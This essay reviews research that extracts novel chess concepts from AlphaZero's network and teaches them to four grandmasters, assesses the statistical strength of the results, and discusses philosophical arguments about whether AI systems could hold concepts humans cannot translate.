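AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in the program that people don't have, and then tried to teach them to people.

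AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, guided by a network that suggests moves and judges positions. For a given position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with others it had considered and found worse. They assumed that some concept explained the preference and that a single direction v in the network's activations represented it. They then looked for the vector v that makes

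Σ|vᵢ| as small as possible, subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t,

where zₜ⁺ is the activation after t moves of the preferred continuation and zₜ⁻ the one after t moves of a worse continuation. Suppose the activations are (3, 1) and (1, 2). Then v = (1, 0) meets the condition, because 3 is greater than 1, and v = (0, 1) doesn't. Keeping the sum small favors vectors with few nonzero entries. (A vector of zeros also meets the condition as written, so a working version has to exclude it.) If AlphaZero preferred a continuation because it avoided something, the inequality runs the other way.

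To get difficult concepts, they used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. This produced many vectors, most of them useless, so they applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions showing the concept, and trained it on some of these positions. A useful concept should improve its play in other positions of the same kind, and by more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games does. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
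- **Novelty.** They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, and extracted the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a concept if the directions from AlphaZero's games always rebuilt its vector more accurately than the same number of directions from human games. This removed another 27.1%.

A concept that passes the novelty filter is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but a person may still have had the idea before.

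In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) also tested whether such vectors affect AlphaZero's play. When they strengthened the vector for a known strategic theme in the network's activations, AlphaZero could solve more puzzles on that theme. The concepts in this intervention already had names.

Four of the world's best players, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, took part. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

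| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opposing king, then retreated it to that square. The weakness later allowed a queen sacrifice for a lasting advantage. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four new ones after it. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive aims, and admit that this may not capture it. That description fits much of good chess, so the player is very unlikely to have learned the concept from words like these.

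### How much four players can show

All four players improved, but two of them by only one or two puzzles. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the lessons had done nothing, there would still be about a 5% chance that at least eight of the ten changes were improvements. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would be overwhelming evidence if the error were correct, but it seems too small. Given how many concepts rose, fell or stayed the same, the usual formula can't give less than about 0.32. With an error of 0.32, the gain would still be more than twice its standard error, so it is probably not just luck, but the evidence is not overwhelming.

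It is harder to know what the players learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may only have prompted the players to look for complicated, unnatural-looking moves, though they think players this experienced do so anyway. A control group could test this by studying AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts and then taking the same final test. The researchers made a similar comparison when they trained the earlier version of AlphaZero on random positions, but they describe none for the grandmasters. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

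The scores could also understate what the players learned. In the final test, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. In other cases, the lesson evidently failed. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about valuing space over material, but in the final test rejected AlphaZero's move in a similar position because of a reply that AlphaZero rated as harmless.

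### Untranslatable or only unfamiliar

Whether an artificial system could have concepts that people can't understand depends partly on what counts as a translation. The Dutch word "gezelligheid", a kind of warmth and coziness in company, has no exact English equivalent, but English speakers can learn to use it. Every concept in a network can be described exactly by the calculations that produce it, but that description is far too long to help anyone. It is harder to tell whether there are concepts that people couldn't learn from any description or set of examples.

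Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that AI systems could have contents that no human thought has, and that what gives these systems' states their meaning could differ from what gives human words theirs. Theories of meaning were made for people and fit AI systems badly in places, so a search that relies on them might overlook an alien concept. The philosopher Eklund, who starts from their discussion, separates the question of whether AI systems really understand language from the question of how their meanings would relate to ours if they do.

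In the classic argument on the other side, Donald Davidson claimed in 1974 that we could never have grounds for calling a language completely untranslatable, because we have to be able to interpret a good deal of something to recognize it as a language. This doesn't rule out single concepts that we can't translate. Thomas Nagel replied that people who never developed beyond the mental age of nine couldn't understand general relativity, and that we might likewise be unable to understand some concepts that other beings have.

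*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that probes could read many human chess concepts from the network, although it was never trained on human games. The network's concepts that are new to people also seem to combine familiar ones, such as gaining space and restricting the opponent, in situations where people wouldn't think of using them. But people invented chess and know its rules completely, so it may be an unusually easy case for finding human concepts.

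*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that whether an AI system learns unfamiliar concepts depends on the subject. There may be no better way to recognize dogs than by the features people already use, so even a very advanced system should have a familiar concept of a dog. In physics and mathematics, people have replaced their own concepts many times, and a more capable system would probably replace them again. The essay compares this to a modern physicist trying to explain electronics in the year 500, which would be very difficult. But people did eventually learn the physics, so the example is better evidence that the new concepts would be unfamiliar than that they would be impossible to translate.

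A stronger reason to expect untranslatable concepts is that people can hold only a limited amount in mind. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero can choose plans that require more calculation than a person can manage. A player might understand such a plan when shown it but still be unable to tell which positions it works in. If a concept's boundaries depend on thousands of small details, people could learn the typical cases from examples but would have to guess about the rest.

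The chess study can't show how common such concepts are, because it tested only concepts that another program had already managed to learn. A player who reliably solves new puzzles shows that a concept is learnable, but failure after four examples is weaker evidence that it isn't, because the player may just need another example.
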